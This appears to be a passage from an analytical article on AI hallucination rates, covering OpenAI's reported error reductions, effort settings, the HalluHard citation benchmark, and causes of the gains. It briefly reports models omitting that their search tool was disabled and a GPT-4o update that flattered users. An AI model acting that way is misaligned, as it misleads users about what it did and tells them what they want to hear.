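Multiplying these reductions together may not give a reliable total. On flagged conversations, going from GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-6 Sol would leave one-eighth of the errors (0.627 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.125). But the flagged conversations may have changed between releases as users reported new errors, and the versions compared may not match. GPT-6 Sol first appeared in OpenAI's tools for work and coding, which still used the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the last comparison was probably with that version, not the August one.

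Shorter responses may account for some of the August improvement, since they tend to contain fewer claims that could be wrong. OpenAI designed the new Sol to leave out unhelpful detail. In its example, a user asks whether they can cycle to Ocean Beach in San Francisco without getting soaked. GPT-5.5 Instant covered the rain, wind, temperature, coastal mist and an official warning about surf, while GPT-5.6 Sol covered only the rain and wind.

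On HealthBench, the set of medical conversations also used to test Baichuan-M3, Sol's responses were on average 21% shorter than GPT-5.5 Instant's (1,514 characters versus 1,922). If errors fell in proportion to length, the shorter responses would contain about a fifth fewer, far less than the reported 60% reduction. Sol also scored higher before any adjustment for length (52.1 versus 50.9), so its shorter responses don't seem to have left out more of what the doctors' criteria required. This evidence is only indirect, because OpenAI measured hallucinations on different prompts.

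### How much effort the model uses

Users can choose how much reasoning many of these models do before they answer. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* reports error rates at two of these settings on an internal OpenAI test of error-prone prompts, which are probably the flagged conversations. At low effort, the rate fell from 53.6% with GPT-5.6 Terra to 16.7% with GPT-6.1 Terra. At maximum effort, it fell by 18 points to 4.3%, which implies a rate of 22.3% for the older model.

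| Model | Low effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.6% | 22.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 16.7% | 4.3% |

Switching to the new model at low effort cut the error rate by 69%, while keeping the old model and raising its effort to the maximum cut it by 58%. The effort setting therefore matters almost as much as the choice between these two models. At low effort, the new model makes about four times as many errors as it does at maximum effort. Some of the new model's improvement may come from declining to answer more often, as most of its improvement on AA-Omniscience did.

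OpenAI has changed some published results after a launch. Fortune (2026) reported that the company withdrew its announcement of GPT-6 Astra in September and republished it with different evaluation figures, which seemed to favour the model. OpenAI said the withdrawal had nothing to do with the figures. Later that month, it corrected Astra's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the test. There is no sign that either change affected the hallucination results, but outsiders would struggle to check those because the test prompts include users' conversations. OpenAI has since released newer models, and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, so none of these figures applies to its latest models.

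### An update that increased errors

GPT-6 Luna became ChatGPT's model for the Free and Go plans in October 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). On 29 October, OpenAI updated Luna to give shorter and less flattering responses. Infobae (2026), citing OpenAI's addendum to the system card, reported that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six measures. It still made fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model. The addendum shows the error rates only in a chart.

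| Measure | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length (characters) | 3,361 | 2,970 |
| HealthBench | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.7 | 48.7 |

The responses became about 12% shorter. If each claim had stayed as accurate as before, shorter responses should have contained fewer errors, so the individual claims probably became less accurate. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite when they asked GPT-4o for shorter biographies, but they asked one model for different lengths, whereas OpenAI changed the model.

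The HealthBench scores in the table include an adjustment that favours short responses. In August, OpenAI subtracted 2.99 points from the main HealthBench score for every 500 characters above 2,000. If it used the same formula in October, and the lengths in the table are for that test, the unadjusted score fell from about 58.5 to 54.0, twice the drop in the adjusted score. The adjustment may be reasonable, because padding can raise a HealthBench score, but it also hides some of the loss of useful content in the new version.

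In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that praised users too readily, explaining that it had given too much weight to immediate human feedback such as thumbs-up ratings. The later Luna update was meant to reduce flattery, and errors rose at the same time. This doesn't show that the less flattering tone caused the increase, because the update also shortened responses and may have changed other things. Infobae adds that OpenAI's note on the update gave no comparative results for flattery, so readers can't weigh any improvement against the loss of accuracy.

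Error rates had also risen between earlier versions. Aigazine reports these figures from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, and they are based on prompts meant to resemble real ChatGPT conversations.

| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The latest model in the table reduced the share of responses with a major error by 34% compared with GPT-5.1 and by 21% compared with GPT-5. Half of the improvement over GPT-5.1 therefore only reversed the rise from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1. A company that always compares a new model with its predecessor can report a large improvement after every setback.

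### Sources that exist but don't support the claim

Web search lets an assistant cite sources, but a cited source may not exist or may not say what the assistant claims. HalluHard, a benchmark that researchers in Switzerland and Germany published in February 2026, measures these two failures separately. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* explains that the researchers wanted a harder test because older ones barely distinguished between leading models. On SimpleQA, for example, GPT-5 Thinking with web search scored 95.1%, close to the ceiling for a test in which about 3% of the reference answers may be wrong.

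HalluHard has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. Another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The table gives the error rates for two models.

| Error | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any hallucination, all four fields | About 60% | About 30% | 38.2% |
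| Research questions: the cited source doesn't exist | 38.6% | 7.0% | 6.4% |
| Research questions: the source doesn't support the claim | 83.9% | 29.5% | 51.6% |

With search, Claude Opus 4.5's rate of nonexistent sources fell by 82% and its rate of unsupported claims by 65%. These relative reductions support The Decoder's conclusion that search mainly reduces invented references. In percentage points, however, unsupported claims fell further, by 54 points compared with 32. They also started much higher, so they were still about four times as common as nonexistent sources with search.

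Some of the unsupported claims without search must have come with invented references. If a nonexistent source always counts as failing to support the claim, the two rates together give the share of real sources that didn't support it. Without search, about 61 of every 100 citations from Claude Opus 4.5 led to a real source, and 45 of those 61 sources (74%) didn't support the claim. With search, 93 of every 100 citations led to a real source, and about 22 of those sources (24%) didn't support the claim. For GPT-5.2 Thinking with search, nearly all the cited sources were real, but by the same calculation 48% of the real ones didn't support the claim.

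This resembles the problem with GopherCite, whose software could guarantee that a quote was genuine but not that the claim matched it. A search engine supplies real titles and addresses, so a model rarely needs to invent them, but it can still misread a source or go beyond what it found. In one HalluHard example, a model cited the right source for a claim about SimpleQA but made up some of the details, an error that readers would miss if they only checked that the link worked.

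Error rates in HalluHard also rose as the conversations went on. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later, probably because the model bases later answers partly on its earlier ones. Programming was an exception, because follow-up questions there tended to be narrower, such as a request to fix one function, and left less room for mistakes. In a separate test of 350 short questions, models hallucinated more often about real but obscure things, such as little-cited papers and works in local galleries, than about things the researchers had invented, where they more often declined to answer.

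GPT-5.2 Thinking's error rate was 38.2% on HalluHard and 5.8% in OpenAI's system card, but the two were measured differently. OpenAI counted only responses with major errors, on prompts resembling everyday use. HalluHard used difficult subjects and counted a claim as a hallucination if its source didn't support it, even if the claim was true. Neither figure is the model's general error rate. Both HalluHard models are several releases old, and current assistants may do better.

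An assistant can also fail to tell the user that it couldn't search. In a test described in the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI gave models tasks that would normally require a search, but disabled the search tool. It then measured how often the model's final message didn't mention the problem. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol left it out ten times as often as Astra. This omission can be worse than a bad citation, because the user may assume that the assistant looked up information it only remembered or guessed.

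### What caused the improvements

OpenAI attributes the August gains to better use of the sources the model finds. *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* credits training methods similar to those OpenAI used for Astra. Neither announcement states how much of the improvement came from human feedback, search, longer reasoning or larger models.

Turning on search halved Claude Opus 4.5's overall error rate on HalluHard, but lowered GPT-5.2 Thinking's by only 29%, from 53.8% to 38.2%. More reasoning greatly reduced errors for both versions of Terra, but it didn't always help on HalluHard, partly because models that reasoned more gave longer answers with more claims. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary chat model.

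Larger models generally had lower error rates. Without search, the rate was 85.1% for GPT-5-nano and 71.8% for GPT-5. Anthropic's models showed the same pattern, with rates of 79.5% for Haiku, 65.6% for Sonnet and 60% for Opus. Size may not explain the whole difference, since developers can also train their larger models differently.

These effects can't simply be added together. For example, a model at a higher effort setting may also run more searches, and a larger model may make better use of what it finds. Measuring the contribution of human feedback would require two versions of the same model, one trained with factuality feedback and one without, tested with the same search tool and effort setting. OpenAI could run that comparison, but its published results compare finished models that may differ in all of these ways.
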